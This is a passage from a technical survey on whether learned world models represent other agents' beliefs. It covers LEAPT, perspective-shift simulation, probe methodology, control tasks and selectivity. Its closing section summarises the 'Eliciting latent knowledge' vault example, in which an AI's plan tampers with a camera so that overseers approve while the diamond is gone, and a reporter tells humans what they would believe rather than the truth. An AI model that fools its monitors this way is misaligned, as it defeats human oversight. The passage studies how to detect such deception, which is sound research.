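In the False-Belief task, a person sees which of two boxes holds a drill and walks away. The robot, which can't see inside the boxes, then either switches them or leaves them in place. LEAPT was trained on 30 runs of five steps each. When the robot switched the boxes, LEAPT captured the person's false belief, but two baselines, the standard model and a deterministic version of it, did not.

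In the Fetch-Tool task, the person looks at one of six objects on a screen that the robot can't see, and describes it in messages. LEAPT was trained on 100 runs of five steps each. After the message "brown", its samples narrowed to a brown cabinet and a brown table, then to the table alone after the next message. The standard model kept producing a single, often blurry image. It did better than LEAPT only at the end, when the messages had identified the object and LEAPT's distribution was still too broad.

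In the Table-Assembly task, the robot holds a table that hides a peg and its hole, while the person can see the distance between them. LEAPT was trained on 300 ten-step runs, and its estimates of the person's belief were again more accurate overall than the baselines' estimates. In all three tasks, the person was a simulated ideal Bayesian, so Chen and colleagues could calculate the correct belief.

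They then ran the last two tasks, Fetch-Tool and Table-Assembly, in virtual reality with 12 participants. The transformer version of LEAPT beat both baselines, the standard and deterministic models, in both tasks. The $t$ statistics, which compare a difference with its variability across participants, were 19.8 against the standard model and 9.2 against the deterministic model in Fetch-Tool, and 52.9 and 140.9 in Table-Assembly.

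Those values are enormous for 12 people, probably in part because of how Chen and colleagues set the correct answers. They derived them from participants' messages instead of measuring what participants believed. If a participant said the object was a table, they recorded the "actual" belief as an even spread over all the tables, although the participant could see exactly which table it was. Participants who sent the same messages therefore got the same answer key. The study tests how well the robot interprets messages and leaves out the False-Belief task, so it provides no evidence that LEAPT can recognise a real person's false belief.

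### Imagining a walk to the observer's position

In *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models*, Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2025) use a world model that represents a belief as eight factors, each a probability distribution over eight values. To estimate what another agent believes, their perspective-shift operator starts from the agent's own current belief and simulates walking to the other agent's position, updating the belief at every step. The belief at the end of the walk is the estimate, and the method doesn't generate the other agent's view from a full image.

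They trained the model on 3,000 episodes in small grid-world maps, half generated by random actions and half by a planner that could see everything. A policy then learned to follow a person to an unknown goal, using its own belief and the estimate of the person's belief. Across five training runs, it earned substantially more reward than a policy given random numbers instead of the estimate, and came closer to one given the person's true belief. The imagined beliefs were still rough, with occasional nonexistent goals and misplaced walls.

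This operator could miss the false belief when applied to the boxes. The agent already knows that the object is on the right when it starts its imagined walk. If the model's state retains this information during the walk, the simulated observer will believe it too. The operator estimates what the agent would believe if it stood in the observer's place now, whereas LEAPT replays the views that the observer has had so far. An investigator could fix this by starting from the belief that both parties held before the shutter closed and replaying only what the observer saw afterwards.

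Results from a follow-up paper are a reason not to judge these estimates by reward. *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (Alcedo, Lima and Alami, 2026) replaces the plain walk with a Schrödinger bridge, which finds the smallest change to a model's dynamics that carries one distribution to another. In preliminary results on the same kind of following task, policies using this estimate learned faster and got more reward than policies given the other agent's true current belief. No estimate of the current belief can be more accurate than the belief itself, so the extra reward must have another source. Alcedo and colleagues attribute it to the context and history that their method uses and the true-belief baseline lacked. The reward in the 2025 experiment might also partly reflect something other than accurate beliefs.

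### Where labels for an observer's belief come from

A simulated belief can also serve as a label for training a probe, which matters most when the observer has no belief that anyone can read directly. Every source of labels can differ from the nested belief that the investigator wants:

| Source | What the label records | Why it may differ from the nested belief |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted observer | The probability given by a known rule | The agent may have misjudged the rule or what the observer saw |
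| Learned observer | A belief output on the observer's network | The output may not match what drives the observer's choices |
| Simulated observer | What the agent's model infers from the observer's views | The agent may expect the observer to update differently |
| Human report | A person's answer to a question | The person may misremember or misreport, and the agent may not know it |

Scripted labels are exact, but they are only available for observers simple enough to script. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that calculating a correct belief requires a known model of the environment and is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. Cruder rules can handle richer scenes. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule of inertia, under which people keep believing what they last saw until they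 learn otherwise. On 100 questions about single-camera videos, the system was right 94% of the time, compared with 46% for guessing, and it did almost as well on false beliefs alone. On 200 questions about scenes filmed by four cameras, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 39% for guessing, but that task also required tracking a dozen or more similar cups. The correct answers were annotations, so the scores don't show whether the people in the videos would have agreed with them.

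A neural network can be a less artificial observer than a script, and its belief reports, like those of the agents in *Machine Theory of Mind*, could serve as labels. But those agents' reports didn't influence their policies, so such an observer could report "right" and still walk left. Investigators should therefore check that the reports predict the observer's choices before using them as labels.

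One advantage of simulated labels over labels taken from the observer is that they can reproduce the agent's mistakes about what the observer saw. If the observer watches the move through a hole that the agent hasn't noticed, the script's label for "left" becomes 0. A simulation built from the agent's own information would leave out the hole and put the observer's belief near the value the agent expects.

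Testing such labels on a simulated observer that works like the agent can overstate their accuracy. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a robot follow a simulated person through a house where most of the objects had moved since the person left. The robot estimated which objects the person had seen and updated a map of where the person thought everything was, using the same hand-written algorithm as for its own map. On average, it placed objects 0.356 metres from where the person believed them to be. Replacing its cameras' estimates with perfect information gave 0.360 metres, so perception was not the main source of error. The simulated person perceived everything in view and updated its beliefs with the robot's algorithm, so the test did not cover the ways in which a real person would differ from the robot. Kolb and colleagues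 say that nobody has yet collected people's reports of what they know in a representative household or workplace.

An earlier experiment suggests how large those differences can be. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, paused a cooking game every 30 seconds to ask players two multiple-choice questions about the kitchen. For each of the 30 players in the analysis, a rule-based model estimated what that player could have seen. Even with a full view of the game, the model's answers matched the players' only 55% to 75% of the time on average. The players' answers matched the true state of the kitchen about equally often. The players had therefore usually had a chance to see the relevant changes, but still gave different answers. Kolb and Feigh attribute this to perception, comprehension or memory.

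Such disagreements are hard to interpret because the model may have the belief wrong or the player may have reported it badly. A question can also prompt someone to form an opinion they didn't have before. And a 90-second game yields at most six answers, whereas a script provides a label at every step.

### When the observer updates differently

All these simulations depend on the observer updating its beliefs much as the agent would. The two-box example shows how easily this can go wrong in a Dreamer-style agent. Its model needs an action as well as an observation at each step, so an investigator simulating the observer has to choose one:

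| Action fed to the model behind the shutter | Simulated belief in "left" | Box the simulated observer opens |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.0 | Left |
| Move the object, as the agent did | 0 | Right |
| A mixture matching the agent's habits | 0.05 | Right |
| (The actual observer's script) | 0.9 | Left |

The first row assumes the agent has learned that objects move only when the agent moves them, and the third that the agent moves the object in 95 rounds out of 100. Feeding in the agent's real action gives the observer knowledge of a move it never saw. Feeding in the agent's habits makes the observer expect a move as strongly as someone who knows the agent well. "Wait" gives the right box but the wrong confidence. None of them gives 0.9, because the script's assumption that objects change boxes in one round out of ten describes the observer, not how boxes work. An agent that had learned this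 would have to apply it specifically to the observer, and running the agent's ordinary updating on the observer's views would leave it out.

Related systems make a similar assumption. The agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) can learn how cooperative another agent is, but they model its inference with a copy of their own. In MetaMind, by Wang and colleagues, an agent also interprets others with networks trained on its own behaviour.

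*MIRROR* (Chen, Fong and Soh, 2022), LEAPT's predecessor, allows for some differences between the robot and a person by inserting small adjustable functions, called implants, into the robot's model of itself. One implant limits how far the person can see, and another changes how the person acts. Training adjusts only the implants, to make the person's recorded actions more likely. In a driving simulator with dense fog, six rounds of driving were enough to learn a good approximation of what a driver could see. The 21 participants had fewer collisions with advice based on this model than with advice based on a model that imitated their actions. In separate grid-world tests with simulated people, the imitation model predicted actions better but gave worse advice overall. Predicting actions well therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of what a person sees or believes.

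The same paper suggests an implant for people who are slow to change their minds, which mixes the old latent state with the updated one in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If the latent state were the probability of "left", an observer who saw the object move to the right would lower it from 1.0 to $\alpha$ instead of to 0. MIRROR's experiments don't test this implant, and fitting it to actions could be difficult, since someone who updates slowly may act like someone who saw less. Chen, Fong and Soh also expect the whole approach to fail if the person is drastically different from the robot.

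### Whether the agent runs the simulation

Even a perfectly accurate simulation would show only what the agent's model can compute when an investigator sets it up to do so. LEAPT was trained on runs of random actions and tested on the beliefs it inferred, not on choices based on them. Alcedo and colleagues' policies do receive an estimate of the other agent's belief, but only because the designers made it an input.

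Standard Dreamer and MuZero agents have no such input. Dreamer's decoder reconstructs only the agent's own observations, so to simulate an observer, an investigator would have to add a network that generates views from other positions or take the observer's views directly from the environment. MuZero's latent state may not record where the object is, in which case feeding the observer's views to the model would not reveal where the observer thinks the object is.

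A Dreamer agent that has trained alone with the boxes and never met an observer would have no reason to represent anyone else's belief. Yet if an investigator showed it images from a camera in the observer's seat, its latent state might correctly put the object on the left. The difficult part of attributing a false belief is separating what the observer has seen from what the agent knows, and the investigator would have done that by choosing which images to feed in.

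A failed simulation would be just as inconclusive about the agent. An agent can learn that observers open the box where they last saw the object, and plan accordingly, without being able to process images from the observer's seat. A network might also learn to perform an equivalent simulation internally, without a separate stage that generates the observer's view. An investigator can find out whether it does only by examining the latent states that the agent produces while acting on its own observations. The simulated belief can then serve as a hypothesis about what those states contain, but if a probe recovers that belief from them, the probe rather than the agent may have computed it.

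## What probes have recovered from learned world models

Researchers have trained probes on several world models, mostly to recover physical facts such as the position of a ball. A smaller number of studies decode an agent's uncertainty about its own situation, and a few look for representations of other agents.

### Fitting a probe

A probe of DreamerV3 can read the memory vector $h_t$, the stochastic vector $z_t$, or both. The model computes $h_t$ before it takes in the current observation, so anything a probe reads from $h_t$ alone must come from memory or prediction. This makes $h_t$ a natural place to look for an observer's belief, which depends on what happened before the shutter closed.

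Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed the 512 numbers of $h_t$ together with the 1,024 probabilities from which the model samples $z_t$, but left out the sample. If one of the discrete variables recorded whether the observer peeked, with probability 0.2 for "yes", the probabilities would show that uncertainty, but the sample would show only "yes" or "no". Dreamer's actor receives the sample, so a probe that uses the probabilities may have more information than the actor does at that step.

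For MuZero, the natural state to probe is the root state $s^0$, which the representation function computes from real observations. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that the dynamics function can produce states in a different region of latent space, so a probe that works on the root state may fail deeper in the search.

The simplest probe is linear, with the prediction $\hat y = w \cdot x + b$ for a latent state $x$. A nonlinear probe is a small network, which in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's experiments had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It can find information in a more tangled form, but it can also do more of the work itself. The usual score for either is

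$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the average scores below 0.

A probe should be tested on episodes it wasn't trained on. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider collected 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, trained their probes on 80% of them and tested on the rest. Splitting frames at random would make the test too easy. Consecutive frames look nearly identical, and the observer's belief may not change for many steps while the shutter is closed, so a probe could recognise a round from its training data and repeat the label. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used semi-random actions to cover a wide range of situations. A study of deception would also need rounds in which the agent follows its own policy, since random actions would rarely form a plan.

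A probe's score means little without baselines to compare it with. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) used probes to test whether models remembered the walls of a maze. One baseline, a constant guess, was right 80.8% of the time in the smaller maze. Another used only the current image, and in the larger maze the memory models barely beat it on walls. Some other experiments probe an untrained network to see what the architecture provides without learning. Others shuffle the labels to see how well a probe scores when there is nothing to find.

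### Positions and velocities

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise in steps. Neither belongs to the Dreamer or MuZero families, but both learn to predict what the agent will see, as Dreamer does. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game, read the true positions from the console's memory, and fitted probes at every layer. The best $R^2$ values for Breakout were:

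| Probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
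| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are weak evidence because a probe on raw pixels does equally well. The paddle slides along a single row, so a linear probe can find it by weighting the pixels in that row by their position. The ball is better evidence because the raw-pixel probe fails on it completely. But IRIS's image encoder already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that makes the predictions raised this only to 0.85. Most of what the probe recovered was therefore a good description of the current image.

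In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND, and nonlinear probes reached about 0.99 in both. Zhang used five-fold cross-validation but does not say whether each game's frames were kept in the same fold. If they were not, similar frames in the training and test sets may have inflated the scores. Zhang also shifted IRIS's hidden states along the probes' directions, which changed the model's predictions.

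The choice of layer can determine the result. At one late layer of DIAMOND, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. Someone who tried only a linear probe at that layer would have concluded that the model no longer encoded the ball's horizontal position.

A single frame doesn't show an observer's belief, just as it shows an object's position but not its velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed for positions and velocities in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a model that learns to predict its own latent states without any reward. The three simple tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Nonlinear probes for positions mostly had errors 0 to 7% as large as those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities, the range was 3 to 22%.

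On the cart task, DreamerV3's velocity error was 2.3% of the control's when the model received the exact physical state and 9.5% when it received images. TD-MPC2's error was 11.5% with three frames of input and about 131% with one, which is worse than the control. DreamerV3 can therefore store facts that it has to piece together over time, and a probe can read them, though less accurately than facts visible in the frame. However, a velocity takes only a few frames to work out, while an observer's belief may depend on a much earlier event.

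There is less evidence for MuZero. De Vries and colleagues trained it on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a latent state of only four numbers. They plotted the latent states in three dimensions but did not fit a probe. The car's position and velocity formed a recognisable surface, although it was bent and stretched so that states of similar value lay close together. This is roughly what value equivalence would predict, since position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the top. The bending is a reason to try nonlinear probes on MuZero.

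### The agent's own uncertainty

In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) decoded uncertainty as well as facts. They trained recurrent networks to predict future observations, then trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's position and orientation from the network's memory. In one test, an agent wandered at random around a square room and could see only the 5-by-5 patch around it. At first, the classifier spread its probability over many positions. At step 32 of one episode, the top wall came into view and the prediction narrowed to three neighbouring states, and about 20 steps later the uncertainty was gone.

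The labels in this experiment were true positions, not probabilities. A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns to output $p(\text{position} \mid \text{latent state})$, which equals the agent's correct belief if the latent state retains all the relevant history. If it doesn't, the output may be uncertain because information was lost. For example, a probe would give each box 0.5 if the latent state had no record of the object, but also if the agent had kept track of the object and didn't know which box it was in. The binned probe suggested earlier for nested beliefs would have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues' result is convincing because the decoded uncertainty shrank when an informative observation arrived.

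Their experiments with objects show how much depends on whether a fact matters for prediction. When objects stood in the same places in every episode, the classifier located them easily, but Guo and colleagues suspect that it had simply memorised where they were. When the positions varied, the networks kept almost no information about objects that had gone out of view. The experimenters then compared ordinary objects with objects that teleported the agent back to its starting point on contact:

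| Network trained to | Loss, ordinary objects | Loss, teleporting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the next frame | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| Recognise observations up to 30 steps ahead | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Do the same, given the agent's actions | 0.164 | 0.086 |

A lower loss means better decoding. With teleporting objects, the networks retained an object's location after the agent had turned away. Networks should retain an observer's belief in the same way.

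How far ahead a model is trained to predict also affects what probes can recover. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, trained agents' memories on first-person views of a randomly generated city and decoded a top-down map of the city from them. Buildings appeared on the map as the agent saw them and stayed there after they left its view. Training the model to predict further ahead improved the maps, up to a point. Gregor and colleagues argue that next-step prediction is enough in theory but gives a weak training signal in practice, because the last few frames are usually enough to predict the next one well. DreamerV3's dynamics loss trains the model to predict one step ahead, so the model may be slow to learn about an observer's belief that has no visible effect until the observer opens a box.

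Information can also be present in a form that a probe can't easily use. One of Gregor and colleagues' agents stored all its past vectors in memory, yet the maps decoded from that memory were worse than those decoded from a memory that compressed the vectors. The stored vectors probably contained the map, but the decoder could not extract it. Lambrechts and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating mutual information, which measures information however it is encoded, but their method doesn't produce a decoder for a particular agent's beliefs.

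Decoding is easier to check when the experimenter can compute the correct belief and use it as the label. Shai and colleagues did this in 2024 with transformers trained to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols. With three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that sum to one and can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. As Ehrlich and colleagues recount, the transformers' activations contained the geometry of these beliefs.

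There is a simple argument for expecting linear probes to work here. The probability of the next observation $o$ is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the hidden states:

$$p(o \mid \text{history}) = \sum_s p(o \mid s)\, b(s)$$

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses this relation to justify linear probes for transformers in games of chance. It also considers networks that store the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up in that form. In the tiger game, each growl from the left adds about 1.73 to the log-odds, while the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.85 after the first growl and to 0.97 after the second. A linear probe trained on probabilities would fit a network that stores log-odds imperfectly, so both kinds of label are worth trying. For the boxes, the experimenter would have to keep the observer's credence slightly above 0 and below 1, because the log-odds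 are infinite at those values.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looked for belief geometry in off-the-shelf language models by feeding them long sequences from hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs better than they recovered shuffled or random beliefs, which served as controls. For one process, Mess3, the experiment could not rule out that the models tracked only their predictions of the next symbol, because the beliefs were a linear function of those predictions.

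The basic two-box example has the same defect, because the observer's credence in "left" is always 0.1 + 0.8 × (the probability of opening the left box). A linear probe could therefore recover the credence perfectly from an agent that predicts only the choice. Separating credence from predicted choice requires observers who differ in confidence but make the same choice.

Results are weaker when the data are less artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight possible values in more realistic text. The best layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.49, and the probe's top prediction was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing in advance which beliefs to look for. Of 13 promising clusters of features,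 only a few passed tests meant to exclude shapes that merely resemble beliefs, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

The separation that Ehrlich and colleagues found between beliefs about two interacting agents can break down if the network receives only one agent's outputs. The correct beliefs may then depend on each other, so the network has to track combinations. In their example, the number of dimensions needed rose from 8 to about 22, and the trained transformers also used more. Similarly, when the shutter hides the observer, what the agent should conclude about the object may become linked to what it should conclude about the observer's belief. A probe designed to find a separate representation of the observer could then miss it.

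### Other agents

Probes have recovered facts about other agents for some years. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag and tested linear probes on 200 yes-or-no features of the game's past, present and future. Single neurons in the agent's memory indicated whether a teammate held the opponents' flag, which is a fact about the teammate's situation rather than its mind.

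*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) came closer by decoding a property that the agent could not see directly. Its agents learned, from reward alone, to cook soup with partners who differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve. The agents had a recurrent memory but no world model. Most could instruct the partner which task to do, so they benefited from finding out what the partner was good at.

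Linear probes on the agent's memory predicted the partner's speed at each task no better than a random baseline at the start of an episode, but improved as the agent gained experience of the partner. The probes worked best on agents that had trained with many partners and could assign tasks, and much worse on agents that had trained with equally varied partners but could not influence them. This fits the idea that agents learn about others when the knowledge is useful.

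Probes recovered more about a partner's speed from agents trained with only one partner than from the agents without influence, even though the single-partner agents had never needed to tell fast partners from slow ones. Their memories presumably recorded the partner's movements, from which a probe can estimate speed. An experiment on observers' beliefs should therefore include comparison agents that had no reason to track those beliefs. A successful probe on the main agent would be stronger evidence that it tracks observers' beliefs if the same kind of probe did clearly worse on the comparison agents.

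*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) also tests a Dreamer-style agent against opponents that change strategy, but doesn't use a probe. The agent runs from three predators that switch at random between chasing it and moving to intercept it. Wong gave Dreamer a continuous latent state and compared the ordinary version, which follows one imagined future at a time, with a version that follows several in parallel. This was meant to let separate imagined states represent "chase" and "intercept" without averaging them. The best parallel version, with two imagined states, scored −8.79, while the best ordinary version scored −9.21, where 0 is perfect. In recordings, the ordinary agent tended to freeze when a predator changed strategy.

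The experiment doesn't establish Wong's suggestion that two states worked best because the predators had two strategies. The closest comparison, with four states, also imagined 22 steps ahead instead of 10, so either change could explain its lower score. Nobody decoded a strategy from the latent states, although this would have been easy to attempt because the predators' script determines which strategy each one is following. Even a successful probe would have recovered only a predator's strategy and not its beliefs.

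### Nested beliefs

Searches of research preprints up to early December 2026 found no study that decodes nested beliefs from a Dreamer- or MuZero-style agent. They didn't find even the easiest version, a linear probe on DreamerV3 with a scripted observer and two boxes. In the nearest work, Leroy-Stone proposes a design without testing it, and Moreno and colleagues train nested beliefs into their agents. Mon-Williams and colleagues leave for future work the question of how an agent represents others' views of it.

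Results on simpler quantities give some reason to hope that probes can recover an agent's beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Probes can read remembered facts from DreamerV3, recurrent agents can retain information about a partner's hidden abilities, and transformers can encode whole probability distributions in a form that linear probes recover. An observer's likely choice would be a better first target than the observer's confidence, which the agent may have no use for.

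Language models offer the only direct, though imperfect, precedent. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* classified statements from a story character's point of view, and *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes later work where probes for others' beliefs became more accurate with larger models and especially with fine-tuning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) probes agents that act, but only for the agents' own beliefs about their position, a key and a door. Language models learn from text in which people often describe what others think, and a story usually mentions what each character saw. An agent that learns from images and rewards has neither advantage, so success with language models doesn't show that the same probes would work on Dreamer or MuZero.

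## Telling a represented belief from one the probe computes

A probe can compute an observer's belief from facts in the latent state, such as where the object was when the shutter closed, even if the agent has never estimated that belief. A high score therefore does not show whether the agent's network or the probe computed the belief.

### What the training loss rewards

Write $x$ for the latent state and $y$ for the label, such as the box that the observer thinks more likely to hold the object. A probe $q$ that trains with log loss has the expected loss

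$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x)\big] = H(y \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\ \|\ q(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The entropy $H(y \mid x)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the latent state is known, and no probe can reduce it. The divergence is zero only if the probe outputs $p(y \mid x)$, the best possible prediction of the observer's belief from the latent state. Training pushes the probe towards that prediction whether or not the agent also makes it.

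Suppose a Dreamer agent trained alone with the boxes and the shutter. Its latent state describes both and may also retain where the object was a few steps ago. An investigator then adds an observer to the labels but not to the agent's world. With enough examples, a flexible probe can learn the observer's script from those labels and apply it to the facts in the latent state, so it could score perfectly even though the agent has never encountered an observer.

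### Rounds that separate the two beliefs

The choice of test rounds can rule out some simpler ways for a probe to succeed. In every round below, the object starts on the left and the shutter ends up closed. The observer then gives 0.9 to the box where it last saw the object.

| What the object does | Where the agent believes it is | Observer's credence in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | left | 0.9 |
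| Moves before the shutter closes | right | 0.1 |
| Moves after the shutter closes | right | 0.9 |

The agent and the observer have different beliefs only after a hidden move. A probe can therefore do well by outputting the agent's own belief if hidden moves are rare, or the opposite if they are very common. For example, if a trained agent makes a hidden move in 95 rounds out of 100, a probe can score 95% by locating the object and outputting the other box.

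A better test uses equal numbers of open and hidden moves, starting equally often from each box. The object's present location, its starting box and the timing of the move then each predict the observer's belief only half the time. A linear probe that can read these facts separately still does no better than chance, because the belief depends on how they combine. The observer believes the object is in its starting box if the move was hidden and in the other box if it was open, and a weighted sum of the facts can't express that reversal.

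Even this test does not rule out that a linear probe reads the answer from the agent's memory of where the object was when the shutter closed.

A secret peephole that the agent can't detect doesn't distinguish a probe that reads a nested belief from one that computes it. The peephole changes what the observer believes without changing where the object goes, but the agent's history of observations and actions is the same with or without it. Dreamer's memory vector is therefore the same too, as is the distribution from which it draws the stochastic vector, so any probe must give the same distribution of answers in both cases. Adding secret-peephole rounds to the training data would only pull the probe's answers towards an average of the two labels. Such rounds are still useful for catching mistakes, because a probe whose answers depend on whether the peephole is present must be picking up some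 clue that the experimenter meant to hide.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could get these labels right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

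| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer increased its selectivity, but dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not do so consistently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

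The boxes have no vocabulary, so an investigator would have to tie the random labels to something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to adapt the method. Its labels depended partly on a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among those states. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases reported for the main layers, so their performance did not come from position alone.

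For the boxes, the equivalent of position is the type of round, such as "starts on the left, hidden move". Shuffling labels within a type would change nothing, because the script gives the observer the same belief in every round of that type. Giving each type a random label would detect a probe that had memorised the types, but not one that had learned the rule "find where the object was when the shutter closed". A probe that had learned the rule would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it had computed the belief itself.

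Control tasks have met other objections. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them beyond that. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) says that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't apply when a probe couldn't have memorised the labels from the surface of the input.

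Random networks pass on a good deal of information about their inputs, as Belinkov points out, so a probe should at least do better on a trained network than on an untrained one. But a higher score doesn't show that the trained network represents the belief. Training to predict images could make the object and the shutter easier to read, and the probe could then compute the belief from them. Belinkov also describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained language models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied. Probes could still learn to predict that property, even though the models had no use for it.

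### How simple the probe should be

A weaker probe can compute less, so its successes are more informative. One group that Belinkov discusses instead recommends the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the network holds. But a latent state already holds full information about the observer's belief if it holds the facts that determine it, so this estimate doesn't show whether the network has computed the belief. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a measure better suited to the boxes, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the latent states. This number is higher when the probe has to be complicated, so a belief that the network has already computed should need fewer bits. The measure has no threshold that marks a belief as represented, so it is most useful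 for comparisons.

Simple probes can also miss what a network represents. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a transformer that had learned to produce legal moves, from lists of earlier moves alone, in Othello, a board game in which players turn over opposing discs that they trap in a line. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of the board from the transformer's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

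Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code for the board by changing the probe's labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black, white or empty. At the last layer they tested, this raised a linear probe's accuracy from 74.4% to 99.5%. The nonlinear probe for black and white had reached 98.3%. A probe on an untrained network reached 34.5%, and guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game reached 61.8%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar features of the board.

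To convert "mine" to "black", a probe has to swap the colours on every other turn. A linear probe can't do this for the same reason it can't combine the starting box with the timing of a move.

A world model might likewise represent the observer's belief relative to the agent's own. The latent state might record whether the observer is right or mistaken about the object, with no variable for "the observer thinks it is on the left". As noted, this could be enough for MuZero. A linear probe would then decode "mistaken" but not "left". Investigators should try both labels, but each additional label makes a chance success more likely, so they should choose the labels using one set of trained agents and confirm the result on another.

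### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines a general form of this problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. Since the system predicted the video correctly, it must in some sense have worked out that the tampering would happen. The developers therefore train a "reporter", an extra output on the same network, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

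Researchers can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to label correctly, and two very different reporters would have the same loss on these cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's understanding of the situation into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. When a plan is too clever for people to follow, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe even if it isn't.

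A probe for nested beliefs could go wrong in the same way. The investigator wants it to translate the agent's estimate of the observer's belief, but it could instead take the physical facts from the latent state and simulate the observer. It might then output what the observer really believes rather than what the agent thinks the observer believes. In the vault case, the developers want the truth and might get a person's belief instead.

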